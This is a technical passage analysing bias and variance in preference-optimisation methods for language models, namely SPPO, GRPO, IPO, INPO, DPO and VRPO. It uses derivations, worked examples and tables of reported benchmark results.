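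Repeating the comparisons shrinks this selection bias only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. With five verdicts per pair, the apparent best would still win roughly 65% of the time, and with a hundred, about 53%. Picking the responses with one set of verdicts and estimating their win rates with another takes far fewer verdicts. The win rates in the second set would average 50% even without repeated comparisons.

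Selection causes an error even if the judge never contradicts itself. Suppose the judge ranks all possible responses in a strict order. The best of five beats the other four, so its estimated win rate is 1, or 0.9 if its comparison with itself counts as a tie. But the best of five random draws beats, on average, 5/6 of the policy's responses, or 83%. Repeating the comparisons cannot correct this, since every verdict is already right. Comparing the response with opponents that had no part in its selection would correct the estimate, and a larger group would narrow the gap.

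In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each response with a reward model, then ran DPO with the highest-scored response as the preferred one and the lowest-scored as the rejected one. Results on AlpacaEval 2 mostly fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew.

Luck at the top does not seem to have been the main cause, because the highest-scored response remained a good choice of winner. Xiao and colleagues took 200 samples per prompt, marked seven points in the distribution of scores, and trained each of the four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. A response about two standard deviations below the mean was a better choice of loser than the lowest-scored response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a winner two standard deviations above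 the mean with a loser two below gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points higher than the usual pairing of highest against lowest.

Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that the model learns little from avoiding it. Their method uses the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of a random five as the loser, and its performance improved with more samples up to a point. A reward model of this kind gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring the candidates again would not have changed the choice.

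### Comparing a response with itself

SPPO counts a response's tie with itself as one of its $K$ comparisons. If $\bar p$ is the response's average preference probability against the other $K-1$ responses, the estimate satisfies

$$\widehat P - \tfrac12 = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(\bar p - \tfrac12\right)$$

On average, the estimate is four fifths as far from 1/2 as the true win rate at $K = 5$, and only half as far at $K = 2$. Leaving selection aside, a response whose true win rate is 0.8 gets an average estimate of 0.74 at $K = 5$ and 0.65 at $K = 2$, so its average target is 240 or 150 instead of 300. Asking the judge again doesn't reduce this shrinkage, because the tie is exactly 1/2 by definition. Adding opponents does, and at $K = 20$ the shrinkage is only 5%.

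This error is the easiest to undo because its size is known exactly. Multiplying $\eta$ by $K/(K-1)$ removes it. Without this correction, SPPO at $\eta = 1000$ has the same targets as a version without self-ties at $\eta = 800$ for $K = 5$, or $\eta = 500$ for $K = 2$. Comparing $K = 5$ with $K = 2$ at the same $\eta$ therefore changes the scale of the targets as well as their noise.

The shrinkage can also make an individual estimate more accurate. With a true win rate of 0.8, four random opponents and one hard label against each, the unshrunk estimate has a root-mean-square error of 0.20. Multiplying the estimate's distance from 0.5 by four fifths adds a bias of 0.06 but reduces the random error to 0.16, so the total root-mean-square error falls to 0.17.

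Similarly, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which includes the reward of the response being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with $K$ responses per group, the result is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times that of subtracting the mean of the other responses. This factor is the same for every response and prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it.

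The factor matters if a developer adds a win rate to another reward, such as a length penalty. Subtracting the mean multiplies the length penalty by $(K-1)/K$ but does not shrink the win rates, because they always average 1/2 within a group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the win rate therefore counts for $K/(K-1)$ times its intended weight, which is double at $K = 2$ and 25% too much at $K = 5$. Including SPPO's self-tie in the win rate would cancel the extra weight exactly.

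### A constant in place of the normaliser

SPPO's remaining fixed error comes from using $\eta/2$ for $\log Z(x)$, the normaliser that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. A result in Zhang (2026), *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the size of the error. Applied to SPPO, it reads

$$\log Z(x) = \frac{\eta}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi^*_{t+1}\big)$$

where $\pi^*_{t+1}$ is the policy that the exact update would produce. The first term is $\eta$ times the policy's average win rate against itself, which is 1/2. The constant leaves out the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, so every SPPO target is too high, by an amount that grows with how far the exact update would move the policy.

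In the worked example, $\log Z$ was about 648 when the policy could write only the five responses, so the missing term is about 148.

| Response | Win rate | SPPO target | Exact log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | +150 | +1.6 |
| B | 0.59 | +90 | −58 |
| C | 0.52 | +20 | −128 |
| D | 0.47 | −30 | −178 |
| E | 0.27 | −230 | −378 |

B and C win more than half the time, so SPPO's formula would raise their probabilities. The exact update lowers them, because at $\eta = 1000$ it gives nearly all the probability to A. The win rates in the table are exact, so sampling noise does not cause this difference. More comparisons would not reduce it, but a smaller $\eta$ would. The term missing from SPPO's formula is roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the win rates. At $\eta = 1$, this term is about 0.008, compared with a target of 0.15 for A.

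Wu and colleagues defend the constant as a baseline, which need not be exact. This is right for the first training step if the policy trains on all its sampled responses, since adding the same weight to every response has no effect on average. But SPPO keeps only the best and worst of five responses, which are not typical samples. The constant is too low, so the targets for both are too high, and training shifts probability towards them and away from the responses in between. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that the constant reduces variance only if it is close to the true value.

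Estimating the normaliser by sampling can be much worse, because it is an average of exponentials that a few rare, very good responses can dominate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Win rates cannot exceed 1, which limits the problem, but an estimate from the same five responses would still be crude and would cap every target at $\log 5 \approx 1.6$, however good the response.

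Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating the normaliser by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the normaliser has an exact formula. With $\eta = 1/\beta$, its logarithm is $\log\frac{e^\eta - 1}{\eta}$, the same value Wu and colleagues derived for a judge with a strict order. At $\eta = 10$ this is 7.7, compared with 5 for SPPO's constant.

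QRPO still has to estimate the share, and Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt to do so. The target is linear in that estimate, so noise in the estimate does not bias the target. With a single reference response per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.7% for DPO. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to the exact normaliser, but the result shows that very noisy targets can work when they are correct on average.

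SPPO can also be interpreted in a way that makes 1/2 exact rather than an approximation. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes training as a game between the policy and a reward function. The reward function must score winners above losers, subject to a penalty proportional to the average squared reward. For a response with win rate $P$, the optimal reward $r$ maximises $2(2P-1)r - c\,r^2$, where $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is $r = (2P-1)/c$, which is proportional to $P - 1/2$ and contains no normaliser.

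This justifies 1/2 as part of a reward, but SPPO fits log-ratios to that reward, and no policy can match all the resulting targets. For the new probabilities to sum to 1, $e^{\text{log-ratio}}$ must average 1 over the old policy's responses. SPPO's targets average zero, so their exponentials average more than 1 unless every target is zero. The trained policy is therefore a compromise among the targets, whichever derivation one prefers. Methods that train on differences of log-ratios avoid this problem.

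### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides its rewards by a standard deviation, which is a noisy estimate when the group is small. Most of the analysis concerns mathematics problems, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. The analysis also applies to hard labels when every response in the group is compared with the same opponent, as in the design of Jia and colleagues. A response then counts as "right" if it wins.

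Let $p$ be the probability that a response from the policy wins. Bay and Yearick show that the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is exactly the group's standard deviation, and that for large enough groups its average is approximately

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{8Kp(1-p)}\right)$$

The bracketed factor is the effect of small groups, which is strongest on prompts with lopsided odds. With $K = 8$, a prompt with even odds gets 93% of the update it would get from a very large group, while a prompt on which the policy wins 5% of the time gets 54%. The formula is inaccurate for such lopsided odds, so these figures come from the exact sum. Reaching 95% takes 11 responses for the first prompt and 69 for the second.

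Larger groups remove this error, but the division still gives lopsided prompts more weight than they would have if training simply maximised the win probability. Under that simpler objective, the 5% prompt would get an update 19% as large as the even prompt's. With the division, the figure is 44% in a very large group and about 25% in a group of eight, so the small-group error happens to offset much of the distortion from dividing. Bay and Yearick calculate that, across 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%.

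*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines groups in which every response gets the same reward. These groups produce no update, and developers often discard them. In the remaining mixed groups, the average reward is too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones. For example, if $p = 0.2$ and $K = 5$, the average reward in mixed groups is 0.30. Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias, though larger groups reduce it.

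The practical importance of this bias is less clear than the title suggests. In the example, a correct answer should score 0.80 above the mean but scores 0.64 on average. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the harmless factor of $(K-1)/K$, which applies whether or not anyone discards groups. Discarding a group that would have produced no update also leaves the average direction of training unchanged. Yang and colleagues note that the bias disappears when one averages over all groups. The bias would, however, change the balance between prompts if a developer kept resampling the same prompt until it produced a mixed group.

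A more serious problem for pairwise judges is that the division discards the size of the differences between responses. With two responses per prompt, it keeps only the sign of the difference, as Gao and colleagues point out. A soft label of 0.51 then produces the same update as one of 0.99, so soft labels have no advantage over hard ones. In larger groups, the division gives nearly equal responses the same overall spread as very different ones.

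Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the benefit of extra comparisons where the noise is worst. If five responses are equally good, more verdicts per pair bring their estimated win rates closer to 1/2, but the division scales the remaining differences back up to full size. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits this division, so its updates shrink as the win rates converge.

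## Can a method learn from one comparison per pair without bias?

SPPO estimates win rates and then trains on them, which is why it has the self-tie and the fixed normaliser. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in place of DPO, skips the estimate and needs only one hard label per pair. On average, its gradient is the same as it would be with the true win rates. This holds only if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, and many training pipelines don't choose pairs that way.

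### The IPO loss

IPO looks for a policy that wins as often as possible against responses from a fixed distribution $\mu$, subject to the usual KL penalty. Write $q(y) = P(y \succ \mu)$ for the win rate of response $y$ against $\mu$, leaving out the prompt. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[q(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback with the win rate as the reward, so the best policy has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$. Write $u(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. As in DPO, the normaliser cancels in the difference, so the best policy satisfies

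$$u(y) - u(y') = \frac{q(y) - q(y')}{\beta}$$

for every pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn this condition into a squared error over pairs from $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(u(y) - u(y') - \frac{q(y) - q(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

They prove that this loss has a single minimum, at the best policy, provided that $\mu$ and the reference policy can produce the same responses. But computing it requires the win rates. Their practical version puts a single verdict $I$ in place of $q(y) - q(y')$, where $I$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y$ and 0 if it prefers $y'$:

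$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(u(y) - u(y') - \frac{I}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Proposition 3 of the paper shows that the loss using the verdict and the loss using the gap between the two win rates differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, so they have the same gradient and the same minimizer. This holds even though the average verdict for a given pair is $P(y \succ y')$, which generally differs from the gap. In the five-response example, A beats E with probability 0.90, while their win rates differ by only 0.38.

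### Why one verdict is enough

Expanding the two squares shows where the losses could differ. The term $(u(y)-u(y'))^2$ is the same in both, and the squared targets don't involve the policy. That leaves the product of the log-ratio difference and the target, so the proof has to show that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(y)-u(y'))\,I\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(u(y)-u(y'))\,(q(y)-q(y'))\big]$$

1. On the left, take the part with $u(y)$. With $y$ fixed, the average of $I$ over opponents and verdicts is $q(y)$. This part equals $\mathbb{E}[u(y)\,q(y)]$.
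2. Now take the part with $u(y')$. With $y'$ fixed, $I$ averages $1 - q(y')$, the rate at which other responses beat $y'$. This part equals $-\mathbb{E}[u(y')\,(1-q(y'))]$.
3. Both responses have the same distribution, so $y'$ can be renamed $y$. The left side is then $\mathbb{E}[(2q(y)-1)\,u(y)]$.
4. On the right, multiplying out gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)\,q(y)]$ from the products that involve one response, and $-2\,\mathbb{E}[u(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[q(y')]$ from the mixed products, because the responses are independent. A distribution wins half its games against itself, so $\mathbb{E}[q] = 1/2$, and the right side is also $\mathbb{E}[(2q(y)-1)\,u(y)]$.

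The argument works because the log-ratio difference is one term for $y$ minus one term for $y'$. Each term can then be averaged separately over all possible opponents, which turns the verdicts into win rates.

Every comparison can enter the loss twice, once with the winner first and $I = 1$, and once with the loser first and $I = 0$. Using both entries lowers the variance. Their average is, up to a constant,

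$$\left(u(y_w) - u(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

so every pair has the same training target, $1/(2\beta)$, in favour of the winner.

If a judge labelled the same pair many times, the average target would be $(p - 1/2)/\beta$, where $p$ is the preference probability. For A against D in the example, this is $0.05/\beta$, far below the correct $0.18/\beta$. For A against E, it is $0.40/\beta$, slightly above the correct $0.38/\beta$. No set of log-ratios can match all ten of these averages. The least-squares fit gives each response a log-ratio of $(w - 1/2)/\beta$, where $w$ is its win rate, the average of its row in the table. The errors on individual pairs therefore disappear once the loss covers all the pairs.

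### Iterative Nash Policy Optimization

The distribution $\mu$ can also be the policy itself. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) generate both responses from the current policy. They prove that the expected gradient of the IPO loss then points in the same direction as the gradient for self-play, in which the policy improves its win rate against a frozen copy of itself, subject to a KL penalty. Training settles at the Nash equilibrium of that game.

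Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, organise this into rounds, as SPPO does. Their method, INPO, aims in round $t$ for the policy

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto m_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}, \qquad m_t(y) = \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ has the same meaning as in SPPO (Zhang and colleagues use the symbol for its reciprocal). The mixture $m_t$ keeps the new policy close both to the previous round's policy and to the reference policy. With $\beta = 0$, the formula is SPPO's exact update. INPO approximates it by minimising

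$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{m_t(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{m_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$$

over pairs from $\pi_t$ with one hard label each. Proposition 6 of the paper shows that this loss equals the version with true win rates, up to a constant. The proof is the one above with $\pi_t$ in place of $\mu$, since the logarithm of $m_t$ also splits into one term per response. Zhang and colleagues used $\eta = 200$ and $\eta\beta = 1/3$, so every pair had a target of 100. INPO therefore avoids SPPO's errors from the self-tie and the fixed normaliser.

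### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a policy writes three responses, rock, paper and scissors, each with probability 1/3, and a judge compares them by the rules of the game, so its preferences are cyclic. Every response has a win rate of 1/2, so training should change nothing. Each comparison of two different responses still has a winner, and the loss pushes the winner up and the loser down by equal amounts. These updates cancel on average because each response wins as often as it loses.

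| Comparison | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock beats scissors | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors beats paper | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper beats rock | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy writes rock half the time and the others a quarter each, the pushes no longer cancel. Paper beats rock in a quarter of all comparisons and loses to scissors in an eighth, so its average push is $+1/8$. Scissors gets $-1/8$ and rock gets 0. These signs are right, because the win rates are 0.625 for paper, 0.5 for rock and 0.375 for scissors. The average push on a response is proportional to its win rate minus 1/2, multiplied by how often the policy writes it.

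The pushes cancel only when there are enough pairs. If the data contain only the first two comparisons in the table, the sum pushes rock up and paper down, although paper beats rock. With equal probabilities and $N$ random comparisons, the average push on rock per comparison has a standard deviation of $0.67/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.22 for 9 comparisons and 0.02 for 900.

Training usually has one pair per prompt, so updates from opposing verdicts can cancel only across prompts, and only to the extent that the network treats similar responses to different prompts alike. For example, if the judge's preference between short and detailed answers is close to even, thousands of prompts will supply verdicts in both directions. Nothing cancels an error peculiar to one prompt, and only limited training keeps the network from memorising it.

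### DPO is also linear in its label

Write $\Delta = u(y) - u(y')$ for the difference of log-ratios and $z$ for the label, which can be hard or soft. The DPO loss for the pair is

$$-z\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) - z\,\beta\Delta$$

The two sides are equal because $\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-a) = a$. The label appears once, multiplied by $\beta\Delta$, so replacing a preference probability of 0.8 with a hard label that is 1 in 80% of cases leaves the average gradient unchanged. DPO's gradient is therefore also unbiased if every step uses fresh verdicts.

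The derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\beta(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - z)$, the policy's implied preference probability minus the label, scaled by $\beta$. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small training step therefore raises a response's probability if its true win rate against its training opponents is higher than the win rate the current policy implies, and lowers it if the true win rate is lower. On a finite dataset, the recorded share of wins replaces the true win rate. The analysis assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network, the probabilities of similar responses move together, and in the paper's experiments the probability of many winning responses fell.

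The bias described earlier, in which a few unanimous verdicts imply infinite log-odds, comes from repeated passes over the same labels. DPO's loss is linear in the labels, but the value that minimizes it is a nonlinear function of them. The value that minimizes IPO's squared error is linear in the labels.

The table shows the difference for two responses with a preference probability of 0.8, five verdicts and $\beta = 1$.

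| Verdicts for the better response | Fitted $\Delta$, DPO | Fitted $\Delta$, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 0.50 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| True preference probability | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Average over all possible results | undefined | 0.30 |

IPO still shifts too much probability after five unanimous verdicts, splitting it 62/38 instead of 57/43 if the responses start out equally likely. But the error is bounded, and it averages out over many such pairs even if training fully minimizes the loss on each one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong, in the same three-response experiment where DPO put all the probability on the top response.

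An unbiased gradient of the DPO loss is also not the gradient of the objective behind it, which is true reward minus the KL penalty. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) show that the two gradients can point in different directions even when Bradley-Terry holds and both responses come from the current policy. DPO's gradient compares preference probabilities, which flatten out for large reward differences, while the objective depends on the rewards themselves. More verdicts would not remove this mismatch, but Feng and colleagues reduce it by changing how they sample the pairs.

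### Which pairs keep the label unbiased?

The responses must be independent draws from the distribution against which the method is meant to measure win rates. If the pairs come from another model, IPO's labels are unbiased estimates of win rates against that model instead. In the five-response example, C has a higher win rate than D against the policy, 0.52 to 0.47. If the pairs came from a model that almost always writes A or B, D would have the higher win rate, about 0.43 to 0.33, and IPO would rank D above C. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for some judges with a consistent ranking, the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last.

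Independent draws also randomise the order in which the judge sees the two responses, so order effects add noise but no bias.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, show how to train on pairs from a different distribution. They sample a third response $y''$ from the policy that serves as the opponent and ask the judge to compare it with each member of the pair. They then replace the target with the difference between the two verdicts, divided by $\beta$. For any given pair, this difference averages exactly $q(y) - q(y')$, so it doesn't matter how the pair was chosen. This requires one more response and one more verdict per pair.

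Keeping only the best and worst of $K$ responses breaks the condition. The winner and loser then have different distributions, and each is paired with an extreme response instead of a typical one. Suppose the judge ranks all responses in a strict order and the policy generates eight per prompt. A response that beats 60% of the policy's output would win 60% of its random pairs. But it is the best of its eight with probability $0.6^7$ and the worst with probability $0.4^7$, so it wins 94% of the best-worst pairs that include it.

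Training on the best and worst of eight responses instead of random pairs changes what the policy learns, even though every verdict is correct. Random pairs lead to a fitted gap between two responses of $\eta$ times the difference in their win rates, ignoring the KL penalty. With the best and worst of eight, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios are close to a step function at the median.

| Win rates of the two responses | Fitted gap, random pairs | Fitted gap, best and worst of 8 |
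|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | $0.20\,\eta$ | about $0.44\,\eta$ |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | $0.35\,\eta$ | about $0.03\,\eta$ |

The policy learns to prefer the better half of its responses to the worse half, but learns almost nothing about differences within each half. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction for a different objective, the expected utility of a response to a particular user. It shows that independent pairs give an unbiased gradient, while pairs selected from a pool give the gradient of an objective tilted by the selection rule.

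Zhang and colleagues call drawing both responses from the current policy "crucial" for Proposition 6, but in their INPO experiments they trained on the best and worst of eight responses. They found these through a tournament, judged by a preference model, in which winners played winners and losers played losers. They then compared the overall winner with the overall loser and kept the pair only if the winner won again, which brought the total to eleven comparisons per prompt. Discarding the pairs in which the loser won introduces another bias. If the judge prefers the tournament's winner with probability 0.6, the label favours that response in all of the remaining pairs, and the contrary verdicts that should offset part of the update toward it are missing.

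The results were still good. The table shows win rates after training that started from two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, with the same preference model as judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, from a fine-tuned base model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, from the Instruct model | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0% | 10.2% | 24.8% | 21.2% |
| DPO in rounds | 28.5% | 29.6% | 35.4% | 37.1% |
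| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% | 41.8% | 42.5% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that INPO may benefit from avoiding errors in estimated win rates. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the pairs did not meet the condition under which a single verdict is unbiased. The KL penalty explains little of INPO's lead over SPPO, since removing it lowered the score by only about one point on each benchmark. Tuning may explain some of the lead, since Zhang and colleagues searched over five values of INPO's $\eta$ and ran SPPO from its official code.

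Calandriello and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy and used soft labels from a preference model. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles. The language model PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred summaries from IPO to those from DPO 61% of the time. This shows that training on random pairs can work, but it doesn't test hard labels.

### What a single verdict costs

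A hard label makes each gradient much noisier. At the start of training all log-ratios are zero, so a pair's update is its target multiplied by the direction that raises one response's probability and lowers the other's. Exact win rates give close pairs small targets and lopsided pairs large ones, while a single hard label gives every pair a target of the same size, whether or not the responses differ in quality.

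The variance below is for random pairs of different responses in the five-response example, with a policy that can adjust each response separately.

| Label for the pair | Variance of the gradient from one pair |
|---|---|
| Difference of exact win rates | 1 |
| Soft label | 1.2 |
| One hard label | 7.5 |

All three have the same average gradient, so training on hard labels would need 7.5 times as many pairs as training on exact win rates to get an equally accurate gradient. Soft labels remove most of the need for extra pairs here. As with estimated win rates, though, they would help little if the judge were nearly certain about every pair.

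Updating both responses from each verdict recovers part of the loss. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which this at least halves the variance compared with updating only one. They analyse soft labels, but the argument also applies to hard labels because swapping the responses reverses the verdict.

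## How should a fixed number of comparisons be spent?

A developer with a fixed number of comparisons has to divide them among opponents, repeats and prompts. The fullest Monte Carlo study of such a choice inside preference training is *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It studies noise in the model's estimate of its own likelihood rather than in the preference label, which stays fixed for each pair, but the samples divide up in much the same way as comparisons do.

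### Noise in the model's own likelihood

Most language models write one word at a time, and multiplying the words' probabilities gives the exact probability of a response. LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in the words over several steps. Computing the exact probability of its responses is impractical, so Zhu and colleagues use a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To draw one sample of the ELBO, they pick a random masking level, hide roughly that share of the words, and measure how well the model predicts them. The ELBO is the average of these measurements over all masking levels and all choices of hidden words.

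The DPO loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ needs four of these estimates, two from the policy and two from the reference policy:

$$\hat s = \beta\Big[\big(\hat B_\pi(y_w) - \hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(\hat B_\pi(y_l) - \hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(\hat s)$$

Each estimate is right on average, so the score $\hat s$ is too, but the loss is biased because the log-sigmoid is curved. Suppose the true score is 0 and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The true loss is 0.69, but the estimated loss is either 0.13 or 2.13, which average 1.13.

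The curvature also distorts the updates. DPO weights a pair's update by $1 - \sigma(s)$, which falls as the model learns the pair. At a true score of 2, the weight should be 0.12. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the weight averages 0.26, so training keeps making overly large updates on a pair that the model has mostly learned. Noisy labels don't have this effect, because the DPO loss is linear in the label.

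Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the score limits both errors:

$$\text{bias of the loss} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big], \qquad \text{sampling variance of one pair's loss} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big]$$

The proof relies on the slope of the log-sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, so an error in the score cannot cause a larger error in the loss. The bounds are loose, since the variances Zhu and colleagues measured were far below them. Taking more samples does not change the variance from the choice of training pairs or the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability. This gap corresponds to judge error, although earlier work found the gap negligible for well-trained models.

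Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), has three parts.

1. Take more samples for each ELBO, eight by default. The variance falls in proportion to the number of samples.
2. Draw a new masking level for every sample, instead of hiding several sets of words at the same level.
3. Use the same masking levels and hidden words for the policy and the reference policy. The two models make similar errors on the same sample, and these cancel in the subtraction.

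The second part follows from the variance of one ELBO estimate with $n_t$ masking levels and $n_y$ sets of hidden words at each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B) = \frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_y}{n_t n_y}$$

Here $V_t$ is the variance between masking levels and $V_y$ is the variance between sets of hidden words at one level. For a fixed total $n_t n_y$, only the first term depends on how the total is split between $n_t$ and $n_y$, and it is smallest with one set of hidden words per level.

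The ablations varied one part at a time. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and HumanEval of programming tasks.

| Masking levels × sets of hidden words | Same samples for both models | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
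| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Spreading four samples over four masking levels, rather than drawing them all at one, cut the score variance by more than two thirds and improved results on all three benchmarks. The formula fits most of the table if masking levels account for about three quarters of the variance. It then predicts 1.1 for eight samples, where Zhu and colleagues measured 1.0, but about 9 for a single sample, where they measured 44. The measurements are rough because they come from 128 pairs with eight repeats each.

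Without shared samples (the last row), the variance of the score was about a thousand times higher, yet GSM8K fell by less than a point and Arena-Hard rose to its best value. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate samples may expose the model to more varied data. A simpler explanation is that noise from the reference policy affects only the weight $1 - \sigma(\hat s)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so even very large noise in the score can only randomize the weights within that range. The variance of the gradient, which Zhu and colleagues measured in one layer of the network, rose about fourfold and matches the GSM8K results better than the variance of the score does.

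The full run used 350,000 pairs and eight samples, which took about eight times the computation of one sample but less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. It raised GSM8K from 78.6 to 83.3 and Arena-Hard from 10.0 to 14.3. Judging by the ablations, a single sample would have brought 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained on Arena-Hard, but only 1.5 of the 4.7 on GSM8K. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) derive similar bounds for a loss that uses single responses marked good or bad, and adopt the same remedies.

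### New opponents or repeated verdicts?

The variance of an estimated win rate follows the same formula, with opponents replacing masking levels and verdicts replacing sets of hidden words. Suppose a developer has 12 verdicts for a response whose true win rate is 0.65. The table gives the standard error of the estimate for two judges. The first judge's preference probabilities are the moderate ones for response A in the five-response example. The second judge is nearly certain about every pair, and two of its runs on the same pair disagree only 5% of the time.

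| Opponents | Verdicts per opponent | Standard error, moderate judge | Standard error, nearly certain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.155 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.193 | 0.452 |

Using twelve opponents is best with either judge, but the number of opponents matters much more with the nearly certain judge. Twelve of that judge's verdicts against one opponent are hardly better than a single verdict, which has a standard error of 0.477.

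This comparison treats opponents as free. If writing an opponent costs as much as $c$ verdicts, the best number of verdicts per opponent is roughly

$$\sqrt{\,c\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}\,}$$

which is a standard result for sampling in clusters. At $c = 1$ this gives about three verdicts per opponent for the moderate judge. For the nearly certain judge, a second verdict pays only if an opponent costs more than 16 verdicts. Methods like SPPO and GRPO generate a group of responses anyway, so each response should meet every other member of its group before any pair meets twice.

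Balancing the order of presentation doesn't require repeats either. The response can appear first against six opponents and second against the other six, so that a constant advantage for one position cancels. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, analyse a similar choice about the wording of the judge's instructions. Four calls can use two wordings in both orders, or four wordings in one order each, with two wordings per order. The second design has the lower squared error whenever the wordings differ more in their overall effect than in how they interact with order. In practice the choice made little difference, changing accuracy by at most 1.77 percentage points across ten settings.

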